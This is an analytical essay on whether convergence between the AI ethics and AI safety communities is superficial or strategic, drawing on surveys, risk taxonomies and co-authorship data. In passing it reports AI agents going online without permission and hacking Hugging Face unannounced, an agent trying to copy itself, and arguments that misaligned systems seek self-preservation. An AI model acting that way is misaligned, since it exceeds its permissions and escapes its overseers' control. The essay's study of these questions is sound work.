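# Critiques of agreement between AI ethics and AI safety as superficial or strategic

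## The two research communities and what they have agreed on

AI ethics and AI safety are two communities of researchers and policy advocates who study how artificial intelligence can do harm. AI ethics deals mainly with fairness, accountability, power and present harms, which systems already in use cause through discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation or fraud. AI safety deals mainly with controlling very capable systems and with catastrophic risk, the possibility of AI-related harm on a very large scale. Existential risk is catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

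The AI ethics and AI safety communities quarrelled in public in 2023. Since then, their members have increasingly signed the same statements, attended the same conferences and named the same risks. Critics in both communities distrust this convergence. Some say that the two sides use the same words for different things. Others say that people sign to gain legitimacy, so that outsiders will consider their group's demands worth hearing. Some also complain that one side gives up its own priorities to reach agreement, or suspect that the alliance will last only until someone offers one side better terms.

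### Origins, questions and evidence

AI ethics grew out of several disciplines. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) lists critical theory, applied ethics and science and technology studies (the study of how technologies and societies shape each other). *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) adds human-computer interaction, political theory and law. Researchers in the field typically take a system that an employer, a bank or a police force is using and ask whom it treats worse, who must answer for its errors and whose interests its designers had in mind. The field's two main conferences are FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and AIES, on AI, ethics and society. Both date from 2018, according to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026).

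The worry at the root of AI safety is much older. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that ever more efficient machines could come to dominate people. Roytburg and Miller begin the modern field with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both wrote about machines far more intelligent than humans and the danger of losing control of them. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the worry into an engineering agenda with five items: harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well on its measure without doing the task), scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot fully check), safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

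AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had to collect part of its literature from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community spreads its ideas through online forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with available resources, shaped the field's priorities and supplies much of its money. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, these researchers left behind academia's burdens and perhaps some of its strengths.

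The communities also accept different things as evidence. Researchers in AI ethics usually start from harm that has happened or from measurable disparities in deployed products. Nobody can document a catastrophe in advance, so researchers in AI safety argue from premises about what capable systems would do, make forecasts, and test present models for early signs of deception. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reduces the basic case to two premises. The first is that people can build, fairly soon, a machine vastly better than themselves at whatever it takes to seize power. The second is that such a machine may pursue goals of its own unless its makers align it with human values. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, thinks the fields differ largely in emphasis.

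In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) trace many of the disagreements between the two communities to one about uncontrollable AI. People in AI safety generally expect that continued development will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible, if it is possible at all. This difference leads to disputes about urgency, money and proportionate regulation, and to suspicion that the other side is arguing in bad faith. Two officials who agreed on the probability could still divide a budget differently because, on their account, the safety agenda is broadly utilitarian and counts future generations, while the ethics agenda gives priority to the people who already carry most of the burdens.

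### Whether there are two camps at all

After listing these differences, Bristow and colleagues argue that the picture of two opposed camps is still false. Part of their argument is that "near term" and "long term" are poor names for discrimination and loss of control, since discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and loss of control may come within a decade. Reserving "safety" for extinction also implies that biased policing does not threaten the safety of the people it affects. Most of their argument, though, is about the researchers themselves, who disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified, whether openly released models are dangerous, whether companies profit from talk of extinction, and much else. Positions on these questions may correlate with the "ethics" and "safety" labels, but many people hold a combination that neither stereotype describes, and political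 and demographic loyalties cut across both.

The argument shows that the labels misdescribe many individuals, but the groups may still differ on average. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword, and their results give the argument some support. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had matched keywords from both fields, 27 per cent had matched only safety keywords and 22 per cent only ethics keywords. The measure sets a low bar, since one stray keyword is enough to make a prolific author "mixed". Only 9.5 per cent of the papers themselves were mixed.

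In a July 2023 post, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), Emily Bender, a linguist and sharp critic of AI safety, argued that the word "schism" wrongly implies that the two communities were once one. Bristow and colleagues likewise describe communities with separate roots that in many cases had not substantively interacted. If that history is right, there is no earlier common purpose for convergence to restore.

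By 2026 the dispute had more than two sides. That September, NPR published a guide to the factions, which its member station Texas Public Radio ran as *The AI safety debate is confusing*. The guide lists AI ethics, the "safetyists", effective altruists, and the effective accelerationists and tech right, who want faster development and little regulation. It also describes a populist right that worries about jobs, child safety and the industry's political power, and a group that regards AI as a normal technology and rejects both utopian and dystopian stories about it.

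Even this detailed a division doesn't fit every case. NPR says effective altruists mostly fund safety work while safetyists do it, yet it counts Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute, as an effective altruist. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters*, from the same month, sorts largely the same people into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. Events have also blurred the line between present and anticipated harm. Texas Public Radio reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had gone online when they were not supposed to, and that swarms of OpenAI's agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face without alerting anyone. A real intrusion by a system outside its operators' control concerns both communities.

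### Three kinds of convergence

Agreement between the communities takes three forms, and they differ in how much they cost the people who agree.

The easiest kind of agreement to reach is a shared list of risks, since the parties need not meet or even read each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the problems that 3,555 papers from the two fields address, and found substantial overlap on transparency, reproducibility and inadequate governance. Researchers in the two fields did not negotiate this overlap, so it is weak evidence of whether they would act together.

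People from both communities who sign a joint public statement stake some of their reputation on it. As an example, Bristow and colleagues, in a paper revised in September 2024, cite an open letter asking for a "safe harbor" for independent AI evaluation, meaning protection for outsiders who test companies' models. They also cite letters on non-consensual deepfakes and on bringing general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act.

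A joint research or policy agenda also takes time and money. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is attempting one. Its first conference ended with a ten-point call to action that set priorities for policymakers, researchers and industry, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The call to action is only a start, because an agenda also needs people to carry it out.

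In March 2023 an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems drew sharp criticism from AI ethics researchers, and in May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The cross-community letters that Bristow and colleagues list had appeared by September 2024. The OECD hosted the IASEAI's first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025. The programme included the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the journalist Maria Ressa and Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist known for his warnings about existential risk. A joint statement against building superintelligence appeared later that year. The IASEAI met again in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, and the German research centre DFKI says its researchers ran a workshop there on interdisciplinary collaboration. The Pro-Human AI Declaration followed in the same year.

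### The case for convergence

The usual case for agreement starts from the claim that the two kinds of harm have common causes, so it does not depend on goodwill. Bristow and colleagues name competitive pressure, limited accountability and the difficulty of getting a system to do what people want. Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the point in December 2022, after users had coaxed the newly released ChatGPT into producing both racist slurs and drug recipes. Alexander wrote that the companies could not control their systems and that "nobody is getting what they want" until somebody solved that problem.

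If the causes are shared, some remedies should be too. Roytburg and Miller pair transparency, an old demand of AI ethics, with interpretability, the safety field's effort to find out what happens inside a model. They also pair accountability with scalable oversight. Members of both communities support regulation, impact assessments and many of the same policy proposals. They can do so for different reasons, which political theorists call an incompletely theorized agreement.

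The two communities also have a political reason to cooperate, since neither is large and their opposition is rich. The Standard describes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and his allies lavishly funding committees that support pro-AI lawmakers in both American parties. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and argues that a broader base may be the field's only way to get what it wants. AI ethics can point to documented victims and has long experience of discrimination and labour disputes, while AI safety has donors and, as its critics complain, people in influential posts. Häggström therefore calls the two natural allies against accelerationism.

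The argument from common causes seems to me the most secure of these.

The argument from common causes is the most secure of these. The argument from common remedies holds for broad categories but may fail in the details. An audit for racial bias in hiring and a test for deceptive behaviour are both evaluations, but they need different staff and data. As for political weight, each community could also ally with other groups. Häggström himself recalls a public debate in June 2023 in which an AI ethicist, Melanie Mitchell, and an accelerationist, Yann LeCun, argued against two speakers from the safety side.

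### Superficial and strategic agreement

Critics call agreement between the two communities superficial, strategic or both. Agreement is superficial if the parties accept the same wording but disagree once they specify what it means or requires. It is strategic if they agree mainly for what they gain by being seen to agree. Either can occur without the other, and people who agree for strategic reasons may still mean what they sign.

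Both communities want AI that is aligned with human values. Roytburg and Miller note that AI safety researchers treat this as a problem of control, while AI ethics researchers ask whose values the system's objective represents. Agreement on this wording is superficial but not strategic, since hardly anyone gains by repeating it.

The reverse case could arise from a condition that Bristow and colleagues report. Some people in AI ethics would work with the safety community if its members acknowledged that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies, whether or not the risk is real. A safety researcher who concedes this to win the partnership acts strategically, but she is still agreeing to a specific claim, and she may well believe it.

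The safe-harbor letter seems to reflect a real shared interest rather than superficial or strategic agreement. An auditor who searches a model for racial bias and a tester who searches it for deception want the same protection from the same companies, and that protection is the benefit they seek.

The clearest example of an agreement that is plausibly both superficial and strategic comes from outside the two research communities. In September 2026 the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon jointly called for government oversight, corporate accountability and restrictions on AI development. According to Texas Public Radio, Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulatory body and China cut off from American AI technology. Their positions on China conflict,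 and much of the event's political value came from the unlikeliness of the pair. But both men do want slower development and more oversight.

### What the criticisms predict

Motives are hard to observe, but each criticism also implies something about what happens after an agreement is signed. These implications are separate, since partners who define every term the same way may still abandon the agreement as soon as one of them gets a good offer elsewhere, and a vague agreement may last for years because nobody tries to carry it out.

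- If the parties use one word for different things, the difference should surface at implementation, when somebody has to write the test, the statutory definition or the job description. Signatories of the same text would then back incompatible drafts. If they back the same draft, the wording had content after all.
- If the parties are trading legitimacy, endorsements should appear without later work: names on a page, and afterwards no joint project and no change of method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe how this could happen when groups share venues but keep separate agendas, with each group free to invoke the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover". Silence after a letter is weak evidence by itself, because a lack of money produces the same silence.
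- If agreement displaces one side's priorities, the loss should show in budgets and mandates. The complaint can come from either direction, since AI ethics may lose money for present harms and AI safety may lose its focus on catastrophe. A smaller share of a growing budget can still be more money, so the comparison that matters is with what the work would have received without the agreement.
- If the alliance is unstable, it should break when one partner is offered a separate gain, such as a federal law on catastrophic risk that also displaces state laws against present harms. An alliance that has never faced such an offer has not yet passed this test.

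## How one risk label can cover incompatible definitions

Two groups that list the same risk have agreed on a label, but not necessarily on what causes the harm or what remedy or test would count as success. Groups can agree on any one of these three and differ on the others.

Researchers can mean different things when they call a system opaque. An ethics researcher and a safety researcher might both make this complaint about software that a city uses to sort applications for public housing. The ethics researcher objects that the city never required the vendor to justify individual decisions, so a family that loses its place in the queue cannot find out why or contest the result. She will be satisfied when every rejected applicant gets an accurate reason they can act on. The safety researcher worries that training produces internal computations that nobody designed and few people can read,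 so a model may behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. He will be satisfied when engineers can inspect those computations and find problems before release. The city could meet either demand without meeting the other, because a letter citing the income rule behind a rejection wouldn't help an engineer find out what else the model has learned, and an analysis of the model's computations wouldn't help the family.

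People can also agree on how a risk would arise but disagree about its timing and governance. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees also largely agreed that it would come about as AI agents get better at coding and mathematics and gradually turn from assistants into developers of AI. They disagreed about when this would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Since that last split was between employers, a shared risk label can hide disagreements other than those between AI ethics and AI safety.

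### What each field means by the shared categories

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compare what AI ethics and AI safety researchers mean by the problems they share. They made a separate list of the risks each field studies, with 60 detailed categories for AI ethics and 56 for AI safety. One of them then read the title and abstract of every paper and assigned it up to three categories, once from its own field's list and once from the two lists combined. A category counts as shared if it comes from one field's list and also fits papers from the other. Nobody independently checked the coding. Abstracts describe problems more often than solutions, so the method is better at finding shared labels than shared remedies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identify seven shared risks and treat value alignment separately, as a remedy that both fields study.

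**Explainability.** Ethics researchers study automated decisions that come with no explanation, an inappropriate one, or one the affected person cannot act on. Safety researchers mostly work on mechanistic interpretability, which means tracing a model's internal computations to understand, monitor and control its behaviour. The housing example slightly exaggerates the distance between the two fields, because researchers in both want explanations that lead people to trust a system as far as its abilities warrant. Some ethics researchers have also begun to study how a model's opaque internal representations affect fairness.

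Requirements are misspecified when designers ask for the wrong thing or misjudge what a system can do because they do not understand how it works or should work. AI ethics researchers look for this problem mainly where people interact with systems, in failed communication and in biases that emerge once a product is in use.

For ethics researchers, data transparency means recording where training data came from so that somebody can be held accountable, particularly if the data include copyrighted, illegal or abusive material. Safety researchers want to know how the data affect a model's capabilities, what the model memorises and how well it generalises. A published list of sources might show an illustrator that a company had used her work, but show a safety researcher very little about what the model had learned from it.

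**Distribution shift** occurs when a system is given data unlike its training data. Safety researchers measure how far performance degrades, including when several AI agents interact, while ethics researchers measure what happens to fairness. A system can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a tenth of applicants belong to a minority, and a model errs on 10 per cent of cases in both groups in the city where its makers trained it. In a new city, the error rate doubles to 20 per cent for the minority and falls to about 8.9 per cent for everyone else. The overall rate is still 10 per cent, so an engineer who checks only that figure will report no degradation.

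**Governance.** Both fields regard weak international coordination as a risk, for instance where jurisdictions conflict or standards are missing. Ethics researchers see governance chiefly as a way to assign liability and keep somebody accountable, while safety researchers want it to make systems robust and reliable from design to retirement. A regulator could pursue both aims until it has to decide whether to restrict open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Safety researchers study these models mainly as an opportunity for misuse, which is a reason to restrict them. Some papers with ethics concerns examine who controls AI and who can afford it, and those concerns are a reason to keep the models available. A rule that limits downloads to prevent misuse would also reduce access.

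The fields are much closer on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Ethics researchers use them to look for unfair outcomes, and safety researchers to look for poor performance, misuse and uncontrollable capabilities. But researchers in both fields complain of inflated scores, unsuitable metrics and test questions that have leaked into training data. Both also question whether benchmarks measure what they are said to measure, so requiring testers to show this would satisfy both. On the ethics side, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote Eriksson and colleagues, who object that many benchmarks never define what they claim to measure. On the safety side, they quote Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that a method for detecting whether a model represents a sentence as true might only be detecting whether the sentence contains a negation.

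**Misuse.** Ethics researchers, who already studied unethical commands to AI systems, now also study two former safety topics: jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions) and data poisoning (planting corrupted examples in its training data). The two fields therefore share the label, give fairly similar accounts of how misuse causes harm, and use many of the same safeguards. They differ over which side effects a safeguard must avoid. Weidinger and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also quote, note that methods for reducing toxic speech have biased models against marginalised groups. A team that counts only blocked attacks would judge such a method successful despite this bias.

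In work on value alignment, ethics researchers have developed ways to elicit diverse human values and encode them in AI systems, while safety researchers have a system infer values from people's behaviour or from their ratings of its answers. Each field's main category of alignment work appears in about a third of the few papers that engage closely with the other field, compared with a tenth of papers that do not engage. Some of the engaged papers apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should embody. Others argue that no one can combine plural and contested values into a single target. A system that followed its target perfectly would not reassure people who hold this view.

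Most of these differences can be reconciled when taken one at a time. A well-funded regulator could demand explanations for applicants and inspections for engineers, and check performance both in total and by group. The fields' definitions are strictly incompatible only where one field's remedy undoes the other's, as with open-weight models. Elsewhere the fields compete for money and time, a real conflict that a larger budget can ease.

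There is also weak evidence that labels spread between the fields more easily than remedies do. Of the papers that engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own, 42 to 50 per cent address discrimination and related harms as a risk, compared with 35 per cent of the remaining papers. But only 18 to 25 per cent work on fairness methods, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. The individual differences are not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Papers about the relation between two fields may also be less technical in general, which could explain why fewer of them work on fairness methods.

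### How a ranking can overstate agreement

A common way to measure agreement is to ask two groups to rank the same risks and then to correlate the rankings. Spearman's correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between the two ranks of an item.

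Imagine a group E from AI ethics and a group S from AI safety. Both put weak governance first and opacity second.

| Risk | Rank in E | Rank in S | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak governance | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opacity | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Misuse | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (5 × 24) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6. Someone who saw only this figure would report substantial agreement and probably add that the groups share their top two priorities.

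The groups could then rank the risks again, with governance split into liability for harm and controls on development, and opacity split into explanations owed to people and inspection of model internals.

| Risk | Rank in E | Rank in S | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for harm | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Explanations owed to people | 2 | 6 | −4 | 16 |
| Bias | 3 | 7 | −4 | 16 |
| Misuse | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
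| Development controls | 5 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Inspection of model internals | 6 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Loss of control | 7 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

The sum is 96, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 96) / (7 × 48) = 1 − 576/336 ≈ −0.71. The groups' priorities haven't changed. In the first rankings, each group had ranked only the half of each label that it had in mind. Deleting development controls and inspection from E's second ranking gives its first ranking again, with liability in place of governance and explanations in place of opacity. The same happens to S's ranking if you delete liability and explanations.

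Splitting risks into finer items can also reveal agreement. Suppose E ranks three risks as bias, misuse, loss of control, and S ranks them in the reverse order. The correlation is −1. But suppose people in E take "loss of control" to mean a machine takeover, and people in S take "bias" to mean rude chatbots. Loss of control could be split into machine takeover and deployed systems that operators cannot correct, and bias into offensive text and discriminatory decisions. E might then rank the five items as discriminatory decisions, uncorrectable systems, misuse, offensive text, takeover. S might rank them as uncorrectable systems, discriminatory decisions, misuse, takeover, offensive text. The squared differences in rank now add up to 4, and the correlation is 0.8.

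These rankings are made up, chosen to make the coefficient change sharply. They show that such a change is possible, but not how often it happens. They also show how easily a researcher could keep splitting items until she got the result she wanted, which is a reason to fix the definitions before anyone ranks the items and to publish them with the results.

### What AI researchers meant by safety research

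AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading machine-learning venues. It got a 10 per cent response and analysed 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Of these respondents, 72 per cent wanted AI safety research to be given more or much more priority.

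The sample does not divide respondents into ethics and safety, so the 72 per cent cannot show that the two communities agree. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defined AI safety research as any AI research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems, as opposed to improving their capabilities. Its examples included research on long-term existential risks, work on making models interpretable, methods for measuring and reducing bias, and policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. An ethics researcher who considers extinction a distraction could therefore have answered "much more" with bias audits in mind. Seventy per cent of the 1,329 people who answered in 2023 wanted more or much more.

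AI Impacts kept most of its questions nearly identical from 2016 to 2023. If it used the same definition in 2024, the 72 per cent includes support for all these kinds of work, in unknown proportions.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues against the theory that AI companies invented warnings about existential danger for commercial reasons. He includes the 72 per cent figure in his evidence that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside. Under the 2023 definition, however, someone can want more safety research without worrying about existential danger. His case doesn't need this figure, because he also cites a much more specific finding from the same survey, that over half of the respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

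Answers to narrower questions differ a good deal from the headline result. In 2023 the survey team also gave respondents an argument from the safety community, in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective will try to preserve itself, acquire resources and push neglected variables to extremes. Fifty-four per cent thought this problem was very important or among the most important in the field. But only 31 per cent thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI, while 30 per cent thought it less valuable. These answers are compatible with the 70 per cent, since respondents can want more safety research than there is now without ranking it above everything else. They show, however, that support for "safety research" is a poor proxy for support for work on loss of control.

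Portfolio reports a similar pattern in the 2024 answers. Eighty-three per cent of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly set goals. Their concern did not lead them to a common remedy. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Portfolio also cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. The article says this does not contradict AI Impacts' results, because a person can take an extreme risk seriously and still worry more about something else.

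Even an exact definition can cover very different events if it specifies only the size of the harm. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked more than 270 experts about AI catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. The experts put the chance at 10 per cent within five years without more safeguards. A cyberattack that bankrupted several insurers without killing anyone could meet this definition, and so could an engineered pandemic. Two experts might both answer 10 per cent but have different events in mind and want the money to go to different agencies. A policymaker can learn more from the experts' ranking of specific dangers. According to NDTV, they saw the greatest risk in AI systems that acquire dangerous capabilities and in people who use AI to develop weapons, and also named the centralisation of power and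 the spread of false information.

### Why nobody asks for a definition

In a 2023 essay on the word "consciousness", AI safety researcher Andrew Critch suggested why people put up with vague, confusing labels when definitions are easy to write. He had asked people what they meant by the word and got many different answers. They could all still agree that consciousness was valuable, and that general agreement helped each person's own version of it. Critch called this a conflationary alliance, an alliance held together by a term that its members use in different senses.

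Such an alliance doesn't require anyone to lie, because each member hears the others endorse the term and assumes they mean roughly what she does. If she starts to suspect otherwise, she has a reason not to ask, because a clear definition would exclude some of her allies. An ethics researcher who wants audits and a safety researcher who wants research on deceptive models can both cite the 72 per cent figure to a funder. Each would have a smaller figure if the survey reported their causes separately.

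Critch was writing about consciousness, and his idea applies to AI risk only if people in the two communities gain from leaving terms undefined. This seems doubtful for research papers, because reviewers reward precise terms and the shared complaint about benchmarks is itself a demand for definitions. Conflationary alliances are more likely in public statements, which are meant largely to show how many people signed and how varied they are. Offering a definition should help distinguish such an alliance from ordinary carelessness, since careless people should accept the definition, while members of an alliance should resist it or leave.

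### Agreement on an action without agreement on reasons

The usual reply to complaints about superficial agreement is to appeal to incompletely theorized agreements, an idea from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply it to AI policy, though they write of near-term and long-term concerns rather than ethics and safety. They recommend such agreements where the theoretical disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. Their precedents include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different philosophies adopted.

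An incompletely theorized agreement is nearly the opposite of a conflationary alliance, though the two are easy to confuse. People with an incompletely theorized agreement want the same thing for different reasons. In terms of the three layers, they agree on the remedy but differ on the causal story. Members of a conflationary alliance use the same word but want different things.

Stix and Maas suggest several AI policies that could work this way. One is norms for publishing research that others might misuse. Some researchers would support these norms to protect vulnerable people from abuse and fraud, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced systems. Another is a restriction on opaque technologies that shape what people see and believe. People worried about commercial surveillance have reason to want this, as do people who fear that one generation could use such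 tools to impose its values on all later ones.

The authors support their case with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. These technical and social scientists continued to agree broadly on concrete policy goals, persuaded officials, and helped create the conditions for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. By contrast, the authors say, a public quarrel in 2003 reduced the nanotechnology community to a caricature and may have reduced its political influence. Both superpowers also came to want a missile treaty, and a few selected cases cannot establish that unity produces influence, but they do illustrate that the successful group agreed on specific policy goals.

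Stix and Maas themselves also require agreements to be specific. They contrast a certification scheme based on named safety tests, which people can adopt for different reasons, with the principle that developers should "ensure responsible AI development". They argue that agreeing on the principle would be the worst of both worlds, because the parties would stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return.

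Suppose a bill requires AI companies to report, within three days, any case in which an AI agent used a password without permission. An ethics researcher may want a public record so that victims can hold the company responsible. A safety researcher may want early evidence about systems that escape control. Both can support the bill without resolving their disagreement, because both can tell whether a company has complied.

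Suppose the bill instead requires companies to report "serious AI incidents" and leaves a regulator to define "serious". The ethics researcher is thinking of a benefits system that wrongly cut off thousands of families while working exactly as its makers intended. The safety researcher is thinking of a laboratory test in which an agent tried to copy itself and hurt nobody. Both support the bill, but they will learn what it covers only when the regulator publishes its guidance. By then the bill will be law, and it will be too late for the researcher whose concern is left out to withhold support.

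Leaving a term open can be sensible. Legislators often leave words such as "reasonable" to the courts because they cannot foresee every case. This works tolerably well when the parties have made a specific agreement about who will interpret the word and by what procedure, and trust both. An open term causes trouble when each side agrees to it because it expects to control the interpretation.

Even a specific agreement can break when circumstances change. Stix and Maas concede that people who agree on a policy without debating their reasons may not know where their agreement ends. Suppose a proposal would extend the password rule to developers of open-weight models, who cannot see what users do with their downloads. The safety researcher may welcome this as a way to discourage open release, and the ethics researcher may oppose it for the same reason. Their agreement on the original bill would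 not help them settle this dispute. Stix and Maas add that a quick agreement on one policy may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better one. They also admit that others may reject their premises that AI policy is urgent and that the underlying disputes are intractable.

### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

Another way to handle a term with several meanings is to define it broadly enough to include them and give each its own name. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and co-author of the content analysis above, has done this with existential risk. Decisive existential risk is the familiar sort, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence destroys or permanently disempowers humanity. In accumulative existential risk, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and insecure systems, interact and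 gradually weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

This definition gives the two fields a common label and improves their discussion of causes. A researcher who studies disinformation can make a claim about existential risk that a safety researcher can dispute on its merits, for example by denying that the harms reinforce one another. But the definition does not supply a common remedy. Addressing a decisive risk would require control over particular systems and perhaps limits on building them, while addressing an accumulative risk would require monitoring many harms at once, looking for interactions between them and making institutions more resilient. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list how the two fields could jointly build on this work as an open question, and they treat present-day bias and future loss of control as points on one continuum of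 unequal power and lost human agency.

Researchers in AI ethics may object that the accumulative definition gives present harms weight only because they might contribute to a collapse. A wrongful arrest after a faulty face match is an injustice even if society never collapses, and many present harms probably have no effect on civilisation's survival. Researchers in AI safety may object that almost any harm could count as a contribution. Unless somebody says which combinations of harms are dangerous, how to detect them and when the damage becomes irreversible, people will stretch the category to cover whatever they already cared about. I find the safety objection more serious, because an ethics researcher can accept the category and still insist that injustice matters for its own sake.

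Some evidence suggests that AI researchers do not yet use "existential risk" in this broad sense. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Another version of the question specified that the cause would be a human inability to control advanced AI systems. The median for that version was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4 per cent. The general version covers every route to disaster, including gradual ones that involve no loss of control over any single system, so its probability should be at least as high, but respondents gave lower estimates. The wording may have affected the answers, since mentioning a cause tends to make an outcome easier to imagine. Even so, respondents do not seem to have added gradual collapse to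 the total when the question did not mention it. To find out whether ethics and safety researchers fear the same thing, a survey would have to ask about the sudden and gradual routes separately.

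## What publication records show about contact between the communities

A shared label means more if the people who use it also work together, since co-authors usually have to agree on what their terms mean before they can design a study. Roytburg and Miller used publication records to count co-authorships, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched for papers in one field that discuss the other. Both teams found little contact between the communities, but some of their best-known figures measure something narrower than they seem to.

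### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference series on machine learning, natural language processing, and ethical or trustworthy AI, published from 2020 to 2025. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and kept the 11,831 papers that matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and were classed as pure safety, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and were classed as pure ethics, and 609 matched both and were classed as mixed.

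They then built a network of authors, with a link between any two who had written a paper together. They left out authors with only one paper, so 4,564 of the 20,690 remained. Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two authors from the same field, and got 83.1 per cent. They concluded that more than four in five collaborations take place between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. The figure for safety authors alone was 73.5 per cent, and for ethics authors 68.2 per cent.

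### What the 83.1 per cent counts

An overall figure higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake, because an average has to lie between them. But this figure is probably not an average. Let S be the number of links between safety authors, E the number between ethics authors, and X the number that cross between the fields. The three percentages fit together if

- safety homophily = S / (S + X)
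- ethics homophily = E / (E + X)
- overall homophily = (S + E) / (S + E + X)

Each cross-field link lowers the figures for both fields but is counted only once in the overall figure. If X is 1, the safety figure gives S = 0.735/0.265 ≈ 2.774 and the ethics figure gives E = 0.682/0.318 ≈ 2.145, so overall homophily is 4.919/5.919, or 83.1 per cent. The same formulas work for a second network, in which two papers are linked if they share an author. In that network, the figures for the fields are 46.5 and 61.6 per cent, and the overall figure is 71.2 per cent.

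These formulas do not include mixed authors, who make up 51 per cent of the network. If the count also excluded them, it could have missed most collaborations. If links were spread at random over all 4,564 authors, only 24 per cent would join two pure authors.

However, Roytburg and Miller must have sorted authors by a looser rule when they counted links, perhaps by which field supplied more of their keywords. Under the published rule, all the keywords in a pure author's papers belong to one field. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author therefore can't have written a paper together, because its keywords would count for both of them. If the count had included only pure authors, X, the number of links between the fields, would be zero and homophily would be 100 per cent. The conference version of the paper links to its code and data, so other researchers can check which rule was used.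 If it was a majority rule, many of the people described as working exclusively in one field have also published in the other.

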